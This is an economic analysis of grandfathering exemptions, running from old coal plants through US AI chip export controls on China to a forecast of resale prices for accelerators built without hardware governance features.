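An owner of an old coal plant had much more to gain from an exemption. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to emission standards for new plants, and amendments in 1977 in effect required new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust. By government estimates, a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and up to $2 million a year to run (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022, *Still your grandfather's boiler*).

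Legislators expected the exempt plants to retire after about 30 years, but over 40% of the coal boilers in use in 1977 were still running in 2018. By the early 1980s, engineers could refurbish an old plant to keep it running efficiently. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air* explains that this became more attractive than building a new plant with the required controls.

Long lives alone don't prove that the exemption caused the delay, because the plants might have lasted longer than expected anyway. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, used differences in how strict regulation was from place to place to study 44 private utilities from 1969 to 1983. They found that regulation had raised the average age of the utilities' equipment by 3.29 years, or 24.6%.

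The older equipment had no statistically significant effect on sulphur dioxide emissions. Stavins suggests this may be because new coal plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so an older plant wasn't necessarily dirtier. Most of the years studied also came before plants with the newly required scrubbers could have entered service. Another study of the period, by Michael Maloney and Gordon Brady, found that delayed retirement had increased pollution, so the early evidence on emissions is mixed.

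The best recent estimate shows a much stronger effect. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) compares exempt coal boilers with those subject to the federal rule, allowing for differences in state regulation. The exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a drop from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates stayed constant, half of a group of boilers would retire within 17 years without the exemption and within 43 years with it.

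Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or 13% of the year. Scrubbers cost money to operate, so a utility with both kinds of plant could save by running the old one more. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate that the extra sulphur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion of damage a year. Their 2022 draft put it as high as $65 billion, so the amount of damage is much less certain than the direction of the effect.

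### Investment in exempt plants

To stop owners from rebuilding old plants indefinitely, the law withdrew the exemption from any plant that underwent a "major modification". Routine maintenance didn't count, but owners and regulators disagreed about where maintenance ended. In 2000 Detroit Edison proposed replacing failing turbine blades with a more efficient design. An EPA official ruled that this was a major modification. To keep its exemption, the company had to agree not to run the plant harder than before.

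The threat became more serious in November 1999, when the government sued seven utility companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work going back 15 to 20 years. The industry warned that strict enforcement would make old plants less efficient, because owners would be afraid to improve them.

Bushnell and Wolfram's *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (2012) found that owners invested less in vulnerable plants, but found no discernible effect on emissions or on other inputs such as fuel. Their earlier draft, *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2006), compared plants that had no scrubbers with plants that already had them and so had little to lose. Capital spending was 6.1% lower at the plants without scrubbers from 1998 to 2002. Their fuel efficiency fell by less than 1%, if at all.

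This is evidence against the industry's warning, but only over a short period. The government relaxed the rule in 2003, and some owners may have caught up on postponed work before the delay could cause damage.

### Why governments exempt old equipment anyway

Apart from fairness, the main argument for exempting old plants is that adding pollution controls to a running plant usually costs more than including them in a new one. Stavins accepts both arguments as reasonable but thinks politics explains more. Owners of existing equipment know what a rule will cost them and can organise, while many future buyers don't yet know they will buy. In the 1960s, California's car owners successfully fought a requirement to add emission controls to their cars. Established companies may even welcome strict standards for new plants, because these make it harder for competitors to enter the market.

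The cost argument is weaker than it looks, because an exemption also rules out cheap improvements to old plants. Stavins cites an analysis of small gas-fired plants that produce both heat and electricity. These plants were already clean, but the rules for new plants required additional controls that cost more than $25,000 per ton of pollution removed, 25 to 75 times the cost at existing plants.

Stavins would rather have governments cap total emissions and let old and new plants trade permits. Owners of old plants would then pay for pollution too, which would give them a reason to clean up the plants or close them. The United States introduced such a system for sulphur dioxide in the 1990s, yet Bialek-Gregory and colleagues found that the old exemption delayed retirements long after that. Permit prices, which ranged from 1 cent to $860 a ton, may partly explain this, because a very low price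 gives an owner little reason to retire a plant.

A government can also keep the exemption but limit it. Nash and Revesz argue in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007) that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness doesn't justify them. An owner who bought a plant in 1975 could reasonably expect time to recover the investment, but that expectation is a weaker reason to exempt the plant in 2018.

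### When owners replace old equipment anyway

The delay is short when new equipment quickly becomes much better. Suppose an owner keeps an old machine until running it for a year costs more than the full yearly cost of a new one, including the purchase price spread over its life. If a rule adds *k* dollars to the yearly cost of a new machine, it delays replacement by

*k*/(*m* + *f*) years

where *m* is the yearly rise in the old machine's running cost and *f* is the yearly fall in the cost of getting the same work from a new one.

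Suppose the rule adds $100, and the old machine's running cost rises by $50 a year. If new machines don't improve, the owner waits an extra two years to replace it. If the cost of doing the same work on a new machine also falls by $150 each year, as can happen with computer chips, the extra wait is only six months. The formula leaves out the benefit of waiting for a better machine. Still, it fits Stavins's conclusion that these exemptions cause the most trouble with power plants and buildings, which wear out and become obsolete slowly.

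Owners replace old equipment sooner only if the improvements in new equipment benefit them. If a new car is much cleaner but no cheaper to run, the owner of an old car has no financial reason to buy it sooner, and each year of delay does more harm because the difference in pollution is larger.

Another advantage of old equipment is that its owner has already paid for it. From 1998 to the early 2000s, almost all new American fossil-fuel plants burned natural gas. They were efficient, and their pollution controls cost much less than a coal plant's. Many old coal plants still stayed open, because a new gas plant had to earn back its construction cost, while an old coal plant only had to cover its running costs.

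## AI chips bought and resold around export controls

Since 2022 the United States has repeatedly tightened its limits on the AI chips that companies may ship to China. Each rule stopped new shipments, but Chinese owners could keep using the chips they already had. The prices of these exempt chips are the closest direct evidence of what might happen to chips without governance features after a cutoff date.

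New chips kept entering that stock. Buying and selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, as TechSpot noted in 2023, so a seller doesn't have to prove when a chip arrived. A smuggled chip can fetch the same price as an exempt one.

### Four years of rules

Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 and the faster H100 in 2022. After each of the first two export restrictions, the company designed slower versions for China that stayed within the new limits.

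| From | US rule | What Nvidia could then sell in China |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | Restricts the A100 and H100 | A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 | H20, with much less computing power |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Almost no AI chips for data centres |
| Summer 2025 | Begins to grant H20 licences | H20, though Beijing discouraged purchases |
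| Early 2026 | Allows the H200, a successor to the H100, for a 25% charge | H200, subject to Beijing's approval |
| 19 November 2026 | Restricts Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips abroad | Nvidia had said two days earlier that it would stop selling H200s |

### Buying before each cutoff

The first restriction gave buyers almost no time to stock up. On 26 August 2022, officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to send A100s and H100s to China, according to a company filing. The Commerce Department published its general rules on 7 October. But ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had bought many chips of the A100's generation before the cutoff, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA A100 GPUs in High Demand on Chinese Black Market* (2023).

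Buyers had a few months' warning in 2023. Newspapers reported in late June that the US government was considering tighter limits, and in August the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. Data Center Dynamics divides this into $1 billion for 2023, including about 100,000 A800s, and $4 billion for 2024. If A800s made up nearly all of the $1 billion, they cost about $10,000 each.

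Some of these orders were probably ordinary purchases. Nvidia said in Qian (2023), *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*, that internet firms spend billions of dollars a year on data centres and often order many months ahead. By Kaldor's definition, the four firms hoarded only the chips they bought because they expected a ban, and the order total doesn't show how many those were.

The Commerce Department announced the new rules on 17 October 2023, ending sales of two chips Nvidia had thought were safe (Hetzner, 2023, *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*). The rules were due to take effect 30 days later. Fortune (2023) reports that Nvidia had finished its Chinese deliveries for 2023 and was trying to bring forward some meant for 2024. About a week into the notice period, the government told Nvidia that the rules applied at once, which the company disclosed on 24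 October. Orders worth more than $5 billion were at risk.

The rush before the H20 restriction was larger. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had begun preparing for it in 2024, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, a reprint of a Nikkei Asia report. They asked Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, by the end of May 2025 if possible. One source valued these orders at more than $12 billion, or about $12,000 a chip.

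Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* gives a higher figure of at least $16 billion in the first three months of 2025. Nvidia's sales in China for the whole previous financial year were $17.11 billion, according to GuruFocus' *Chinese Tech Giants Place $16B in Nvidia AI Chip Orders* (2025). Fear of a ban wasn't the only reason for the increase. According to The Standard, Reuters had already reported a surge in H20 orders in February and attributed it to the popularity of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

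Nvidia delivered much less than its customers had ordered. It reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion, or about 380,000 chips at $12,000 each, for the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, all before the licence requirement took effect that month. Its sales of all products in China had averaged $4.3 billion a quarter the previous year, so deliveries rose far less than orders did.

American makers of assault weapons more than doubled their output in 1994, but Nvidia couldn't increase production as quickly. An advanced chip takes months to manufacture, and the H20 competed with Nvidia's other products for factory capacity. A stockpile can therefore be much smaller than reported orders suggest. GuruFocus' *Chinese Tech Giants Spent Billions on Nvidia Chips* states that the three companies had spent more than $12 billion, but KrASIA's sources said only several billion dollars' worth of chips had shipped.

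Nvidia also bore some of the cost. It first expected a $5.5 billion loss from the restriction and later recorded a $4.5 billion charge for surplus H20s and materials it had agreed to buy. It had made the H20 for China, and customers elsewhere could buy faster chips.

### Restrictions from Beijing

China's government also limited the supply. In September 2025 its internet regulator told companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy the American rules. Several companies had planned to order tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025).

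Few H200s reached Chinese data centres at first after the US allowed their sale. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes a first shipment in September 2026 under tight controls. *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (CNews, 2026) reports that two months later, hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China hadn't approved their import.

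On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company would stop selling H200s to China, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200*. The decision also ended the arrangement under which the US government collected 25% on those sales (Dobler 2026, *Nvidia verkauft keine H200-Chips mehr in China*).

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips by renting them in other countries. The Commerce Department announced a rule to prevent this on 16 November 2026, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Nvidia had already begun to limit such rentals. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a quota of 51% for non-Chinese business.

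### Prices in China and abroad

Chinese prices alone can't show the effect of these rules, because AI companies everywhere were short of chips for much of the period. Dividing the Chinese price by the price of the same item abroad removes most of the effect of the worldwide shortage. The resulting ratio measures how much more a restricted chip cost because it was in China. It is not quite a premium as defined earlier, because Chinese buyers had no equally fast chip that met the rules.

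Few prices have been published, and they come from different kinds of transactions. In June 2023, two vendors in a Shenzhen electronics market offered small numbers of A100s for twice the usual price. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a Financial Times comparison of rental rates for 2024. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that smuggled servers with eight B200s, which are newer Blackwell-generation chips, cost about 50% more in China than in the United States.

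*China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that Blackwell chips cost double on the Chinese black market in June 2026. Renting an H100 server around Beijing cost 65,000 yuan a month at the time, according to 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), or about 11 yuan an hour per GPU if the server had the usual eight. One-year contracts abroad had reached $2.35 an hour by then, according to 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026). The latest figure, from Ferreira (2026) in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, is for the B300, a faster Blackwell chip.

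The table converts yuan at 7 to the dollar. The foreign price of the B300 server follows from Ferreira's markup.

| Date | Item | Price in China | Price abroad | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | One A100 | $20,000 | About $10,000 | 2 | TechSpot |
| 2024 | Eight A100s for an hour | $6 | About $10 | 0.6 | GZERO Media |
| July 2025 | Server with eight B200s | $430,000–500,000 | – | About 1.5 | Financial Times |
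| June 2026 | One H100 for an hour | $1.59 | $2.35 | 0.7 | 中财网 |
| June 2026 | Blackwell chips | – | – | About 2 | *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* |
| November 2026 | B300 server | Up to $3.4 million | $570,000–680,000 | 5–6 | Ferreira |

Restricted chips sold at a markup in China in 2023 and again from 2025, but rented for less there than abroad. Sale and rental prices may not be fully comparable, because a small buyer in a Shenzhen market pays a dealer for taking a risk, while rental firms compete for customers with hardware they have already bought.

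Fewer resale prices are on record for the slower chips that export controls permitted. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for the H800 when it estimated the training cost of its V3 model in December 2024. That was close to the lower rental rates for an H100 abroad, but it was an accounting assumption rather than a price anyone paid. Reuters reported in May 2024 that Chinese distributors were selling H20s for about 100,000 yuan ($14,000) each.

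### Why the markup disappeared in 2024

Smuggling was one reason. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. *Thriving underground market for high-end chips in China after US export ban* (Lim, 2023) found that many Chinese shopping sites still offered small quantities of A100s and H100s in July 2023.

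Buyers could also choose legal substitutes such as the H20, and Chinese manufacturers were improving their own accelerators. According to the Reuters report, Huawei's Ascend 910B cost over 120,000 yuan in May 2024, about a fifth more than an H20, so Nvidia was keeping the H20's price down to compete.

Renting an A100 cost 40% less in China than in America, which none of this fully explains. Smugglers have no reason to import chips once the Chinese price falls below the foreign price plus their costs. Substitutes can keep the markup near zero, but rents well below the foreign level suggest that China had more chips than its customers could use at the time.

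There is good evidence of such a surplus. Local governments and companies had hurriedly built data centres after ChatGPT's success. In 证券时报's *算力租赁市场*, Dong Chunhui, the head of a Beijing computing firm, recalls that in 2024 supply exceeded demand, much equipment stood idle and customers often broke their contracts. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that the monthly rent for an eight-GPU H100 server had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. Export controls covered the H100 throughout that decline.

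Those who had bought chips as an investment therefore lost money even though the restriction became stricter. They were like American dealers who bought rifles at the top of the market in 1994, except that the chips were also becoming outdated.

### The shortage of 2026

Demand then grew faster than supply, as companies needed more and more accelerators for inference (running trained models for users). Dong says inference overtook training in June 2025 and that from October computing power was hard to find, even in remote Xinjiang, where much of it had been idle. In early 2026 Chinese demand was up 417% from a year earlier, while supply was up 128%, according to official research cited in 豹变 (2026), *AI淘金潮下，算力租赁到底有多赚钱？*.

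Dong's prices for complete servers in China show how quickly the market turned.

| Server | Before the February 2026 holiday | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 2.3–2.4 million yuan | 4.0–4.2 million yuan |
| B300 | 3.8–4.0 million yuan | 9–10 million yuan |

Securities Times (证券时报) also reports a price of about 7 million yuan for a B300 server, apparently for later delivery, so the June price is uncertain.

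Some of this increase was worldwide. 证券时报 reports that B300 rents had risen by more than 50% since November 2025, and buyers placing large orders everywhere were waiting 12 to 15 months. Dong's B300 price rose about 2.4-fold. If server prices abroad rose by half, as rents did, the Chinese price rose about 60% relative to the foreign price, and that difference would be due to conditions in China, including the export rules.

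The November 2026 rule on remote access shows the effect of policy more clearly. In *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, Stan (2026) reports that after the rule took effect, sellers offered thousands of B300s they had intended for data centres serving Chinese customers. Two people in the trade attributed the sales directly to the rule. Asian data centres looked for American tenants, and their rents dipped. In China, meanwhile, the reported price of B300 hardware went from $2.8 million in Downing's article of 9 November to as much as $3.4 million in Ferreira's of 26 November.

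A worldwide shortage would have raised prices on both sides of the border, so when prices move in opposite directions within days of a new rule, the rule is the most likely cause. The evidence is still thin, because $3.4 million was the highest asking price, and Downing calls the $2.8 million item a rack while Ferreira calls it a server.

It is also doubtful that many buyers paid such prices. An eight-GPU server running continuously for two years supplies about 140,000 GPU-hours. To recover $3.4 million in that time, its owner would have to charge about $24 per GPU-hour, before electricity and staff. In June the B200 rented for about $5 per GPU-hour abroad. A firm might pay far more to train a model that it couldn't train otherwise, but a rental company would struggle to make a profit.

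Rents in China rose much less than the price of B300 servers. The H100 server that rented for 65,000 yuan a month around Beijing in June rented for 96,000 yuan in November, 48% more. The November rent works out at 16.4 yuan per GPU-hour. This is close to a new price index from the data firm SMM, which stood at 16.535 yuan on 20 November, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index*. The index converts the rents of several chips, including the A100, the H20 and Huawei's Ascend 910B, into H100 rents (SMM, 2026). In dollars, an hour cost about $2.36, including tax.

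B200 rents abroad rose by 28% between May and November, and H100 and A100 rents rose by less, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Chinese rents for older chips were therefore catching up with foreign ones, but there is no sign that they had reached several times the foreign level. Averages may hide local shortages. An executive quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* said that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time", because the available chips aren't always the models customers want or located where customers need them.

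Chinese manufacturers supplied a growing share of the country's AI chips. They delivered 1.65 million of the 4 million AI accelerators sold in China in 2025, or 41%. But Dong says the Ascend 910B was as hard to obtain as Nvidia's chips in mid-2026, so domestic production hadn't yet ended the shortage.

Chip investors quoted by 豹变 leased out their hardware for three to five years while also gaining from its rising resale price. With both sources of income, they could recover their investment in about two years.

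### How a governance rule would differ

The restricted chips were faster than the permitted ones, which gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to pay extra for them. An H100 is rated to do about 6.7 times as many calculations per second as an H20. If an H20 cost $12,000, matching one H100 would take about $80,000 worth of H20s, so a company training large models could pay a large markup on an H100 and still save money. The difference matters less for inference, which depends more on memory, and the H20's memory is fast.

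Under a governance rule, an ungoverned chip would usually be older and slower than the governed ones on sale. If a new governed chip did twice the work of an old ungoverned one, a buyer who cared only about computing power would pay about half as much for the old chip, or less if it used more electricity for the same work. Only buyers who objected to the governance features would pay more. The Chinese markups mostly measure the value of speed, so they provide little evidence of how many such buyers there would be.

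Supply could be tighter under a governance rule, however. Factories kept making A100s and H100s for other countries after 2022, and smugglers could divert some of them to China. If a rule covered every new chip that American companies sold, smugglers would have to find ungoverned chips among those already in use. Buyers could still turn to Chinese manufacturers, which wouldn't have to follow an American rule at home.

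If a rule exempted existing chip models rather than only chips already made, factories could keep making chips without governance features. The US Federal Communications Commission made a similar exemption for drones in December 2025, when it stopped approving new foreign-made models but left already approved ones on sale. No reliable price or stock figures yet show the effect.

The A100 shows how long an old chip can stay valuable when its successors are hard to get. Dong says that an A100 server sells in China for 800,000 to 900,000 yuan, or about $115,000 to $130,000, and keeps almost all of that value after two or three years of use. Dong works in the trade, and the claim leaves out an earlier fall in price. At the Shenzhen price of June 2023, eight A100s cost $160,000 without the rest of the server. By 2026 they had lost at least a fifth of that price, while China couldn't legally import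 anything faster for most of that time.

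## What the record predicts for accelerators without governance features

A governance rule would leave faster chips on sale, unlike the export controls that kept the A100 valuable in China. The price of older chips without governance features would then depend on how much of the world's computing power they still supplied and how many buyers objected to the new features. There are good estimates of the supply, but nobody has measured how many buyers would object, so any forecast has to cover several cases.

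### The installed base

Companies had bought AI chips equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, converts other chips into H100-equivalents by their rated speed. A Google chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents (*AI Chip Sales*). Some of the purchased chips were not yet installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if it takes six.

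Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell GPUs, excluding China. These totals allow a rough check on Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which estimates 4.3 million and 2.5 million from Nvidia's revenue.

The world's total computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts more recent growth at 2.6-fold a year. Epoch AI also reports that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 135 million at the end of 2027, when the basic requirement of the Chip Security Act could take effect. But spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year and may not keep rising this fast.

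Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### Failures, working life and electricity

Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years but calls the exact figure controversial. It doesn't subtract retired chips from its count, because recent sales are so large that older chips hardly affect the total.

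Failure rates are harder to find. In 2024 Meta reported about 200 interruptions from faulty GPUs or GPU memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. That is roughly 8% of the chips a year, but technicians can repair or restart some of them, and a chip under constant heavy load may fail sooner than one in ordinary use. The 10% annual attrition in the examples below is therefore an assumption.

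Owners also retire working chips when new ones use much less electricity. Epoch AI's sales data list each chip's speed and maximum power, which allows a comparison for the same amount of work. A data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips alone, so the last column uses double the chip's power and an electricity price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Chip | Chip power per H100-equivalent | Electricity for a year of constant use |
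|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 1,270 W | $1,780 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 700 W | $980 |
| Google TPU v6e (2024) | 410 W | $570 |

At a rent of $2.35 an hour, an H100 in constant use brings in about $20,600 a year, and electricity takes only about 5% of that. Even an A100 can easily cover its power bill at such rents. The A100's lower efficiency matters more when a data centre can't get a bigger grid connection. One megawatt of chip power can run about 1,430 H100s, or enough A100s to match about 790 H100s, so the owner may unplug working A100s to make room for newer chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per watt in leading systems rose 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, a system three years newer does 2.4 times as much work with the same electricity.

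### Prices of old chips in 2026

The rent on a one-year H100 contract rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers. Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall steadily as Blackwell chips arrived. Some customers renewed their H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some signed contracts that run until 2028.

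Prices for used chips are much less reliable, because they come mostly from sellers. HOBI's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth* is a recycling company's blog post. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, warns that the figures are asking prices that vary with condition and type. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, writes for a firm that rents out GPUs.

| Chip | Kind of price | Date | Price | Source |
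|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year contract, per hour | October 2025 | $1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| H100 | One-year contract, per hour | March 2026 | $2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| H100 | Without a contract, median per hour | November 2026 | $3.39 | Narahari |
| H100 or H200 | New, average | 2023 | About $30,700 | Epoch AI |
| H100 | Retired | 2026 | $15,000–20,000 | HOBI |
| A100 | New | 2023 | About $10,000 | Epoch AI |
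| A100 (40 GB) | Refurbished | Autumn 2026 | About $7,800 | Laurent |
| A100 | Used, one forum comment | Autumn 2026 | $2,000–4,000 | Laurent |
| Blackwell (GB200) | New | 2025 | $33,000–42,000 | Epoch AI |

Rental indices also differ. In late May 2026 two H100 indices both stood at about $2.63 an hour, but one had risen gradually while the other had shot up and crashed, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*. That guide puts the second index's peak at about $3.20, while LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* gives $2.94 for what appears to be the same index. Better sales data may come from a marketplace that opened in July, described in SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

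An H100 that cost $30,700 in 2023 and sold for $17,500 in 2026 lost about 17% of its value a year. It would probably have lost more without a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the same work costs 23% less on a new chip each year. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that a new generation comes every 12 to 18 months and lowers what buyers will pay for older chips.

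### How quickly old chips become a small share

Suppose a rule requires governance features in every chip made after a cutoff date. Suppose also that the world's computing power doubles each year and that 10% of the old chips still running fail each year. After three years, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of the old chips still run. But the world's computing power is now eight times as large, so the old chips supply only 73%/8, or about 9%, of it.

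The share depends far more on growth than on failures. Even if no old chip ever failed, the share would be only 12.5% after three years. The table keeps attrition at 10% and varies the growth.

| Total computing power grows each year by a factor of | Ungoverned share after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 22% | 8% |
| 2 | 45% | 9% | 2% |
| 2.6 | 35% | 4% | 0.5% |

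The A100 shows that such a decline is realistic. It was Nvidia's leading AI chip until late 2022, and Epoch AI's estimates add up to about 900,000 sold from early 2022 to the end of 2023. Together, these had the computing power of about 280,000 H100s, or 1.4% of all the AI computing power that companies had bought by the end of 2025. Including A100s sold in 2020 and 2021 would raise the share, but the share would still be small. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 41,208 A100s in the large clusters it tracks, compared with 460,904 Hopper GPUs.

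These shares also indicate when a premium could appear. If buyers who mind the rule account for 10% of demand for computing, old chips can serve all of them until the ungoverned share falls below 10%. That takes just under three years if computing power doubles annually, or a little over two if it grows 2.6-fold annually.

This assumes that the objecting buyers' computing needs grow as fast as everyone else's. If their needs stayed fixed, the same stock would last about 23 years by the formula for time to scarcity, long after the chips became obsolete. How fast their needs grow therefore matters more than how strongly they object.

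### Why owners would run old chips instead of storing them

A speculator might buy ungoverned chips before the cutoff date to resell later at a premium. Suppose a chip costs $20,000, loses 30% of its service value in a year and has an annual carrying cost of 8%. After a year, the speculator has spent $21,600 and the chip's service value is $14,000. Storing it is profitable only if buyers will pay a premium of more than $7,600 over that value.

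The required premium then grows quickly.

| Years in storage | Total cost | Remaining service value | Premium needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21,600 | $14,000 | $7,600 |
| 2 | $23,330 | $9,800 | $13,530 |
| 3 | $25,190 | $6,860 | $18,330 |

If some buyers would pay double for computing without governance features, they would pay a premium of up to $6,860 for the chip after three years, since it then does $6,860 worth of work by the standards of new chips. But the speculator needs $18,330. Obsolescence reduces both the chip's value for ordinary work and the premium a buyer would pay for each unit of ungoverned work.

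An owner who rents out the chip does much better. If customers use it 80% of the time at $2.35 an hour, it earns about $16,500 in a year. Even if half of that goes to electricity, the building, staff and the rest of the server, the owner keeps about $8,200, which is more than the $7,600 a speculator would need. The chip can also remain exempt and ungoverned after a year of work, whereas drivers use up the stock of R-12.

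Storage is more attractive if the chip's service value falls less. If the chip loses 17% in a year, as used H100s seem to have done, the required premium falls to $5,000, and if it loses nothing, to $1,600. But chips hold their value when computing is scarce, and rents are high then too, so owners lose the most rent by leaving chips idle. An owner who stores chips can miss large rental deals, such as the one in 2026 when the AI company Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that its competitor xAI had built for its own use.

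Storing old chips makes sense mainly for spare parts, or when a chip has no power supply and can't legally be resold. Otherwise, owners would keep running them. If the rule made new chips more expensive, owners would probably run their old ones somewhat longer than they would without it, as happened with cars and coal plants.

### Four possible markets

The outcome depends on who objects and what the old chips can still do. The table gives rough judgements based on the calculations above and the results of earlier bans.

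| Closest precedent | Condition | Expected premium | Duration | Hoarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles | Most buyers don't mind the features | Below 5%, after a possible jump before the cutoff date | A few months | Early orders, then very little |
| Machine guns | A determined minority minds, and no new ungoverned chips appear | Up to 100% of service value, or more for a few buyers | From about the second year to the sixth | Users refuse to sell, but few store chips |
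| R-12 | Old clusters need matching spares | High for single chips, low for whole servers | Three to six years | Operators keep shelves of spares |
| Ivory | Customers or laws reject old chips | A discount instead of a premium | Permanent | None, and some owners sell early |

The rifle case looks most likely for a rule that requires only a location check. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power have little reason to hide where their data centres are. Many smaller cloud companies will have to run Nvidia's tracking software anyway to keep buying its chips. Some customers may order early in case the rule is stricter than expected, and prices could rise for a while, as AR-15 prices did in 1994. Prices should fall again once buyers see that the new chips do the same work.

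A researcher could test this forecast by comparing completed sales of two H100s of the same age and type, one with tracking and one without. If the untracked chip still sold for over 5% more one year after the cutoff date, that would mean more buyers object to tracking than assumed in the rifle case.

A usage licence could create a market more like the one for machine guns, since the issuer could stop a chip from working. A foreign government or a company that expects sanctions might pay a great deal to avoid depending on a US permit. These buyers would compete for a stock of chips without governance features that couldn't legally grow, and the premium could appear within two or three years.

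The premium on old chips would not last for decades, because nobody can transfer an old chip's exemption to a new chip, whereas an owner can fit a registered machine gun part into a newly made rifle. If buyers will pay double for ungoverned work, the most extra they would pay for a $20,000 chip falls to about $3,400 after five years. A buyer who needs secrecy for one project might pay more, because the project matters more than the amount of computing it uses. The comparison with machine guns would be wrong if buyers who object to governance features clearly wanted more computing than the old chips supplied, but old chips cost no more than new ones for the same work. That could happen if, for example, those buyers chose Chinese accelerators instead.

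Spare parts could become expensive even if buyers don't mind governance features, because, like R-12, they would keep much more expensive equipment useful. An eight-GPU server with one dead chip may be hard to rent, since customers usually want all eight, and a newer model won't fit in the same socket. At $2.35 per GPU-hour and 80% use, the full server brings in about $130,000 a year. Its owner would pay far more than $20,000 for a replacement chip if there were no other way to get one.

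Owners who close old clusters would release large numbers of spares, much as owners of office chillers recovered refrigerant when they replaced the machines. An operator with four clusters could also take one apart to maintain the other three. The shortage of spares should therefore be worst in the first years after production ends, before many clusters close. The comparison with R-12 would not hold if single H100s cost no more relative to complete servers than they did before the rule, or if operators replaced whole servers as soon as one chip failed.

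Demand for old chips could also fall, as it did for ivory. A bank or government agency might accept only data centres whose chips can prove what software they run. AI developers could likewise allow their models to run only in such data centres. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposes encrypting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that they work only on chips with the new features. Old chips could then run older or openly published models but not the newest protected ones.

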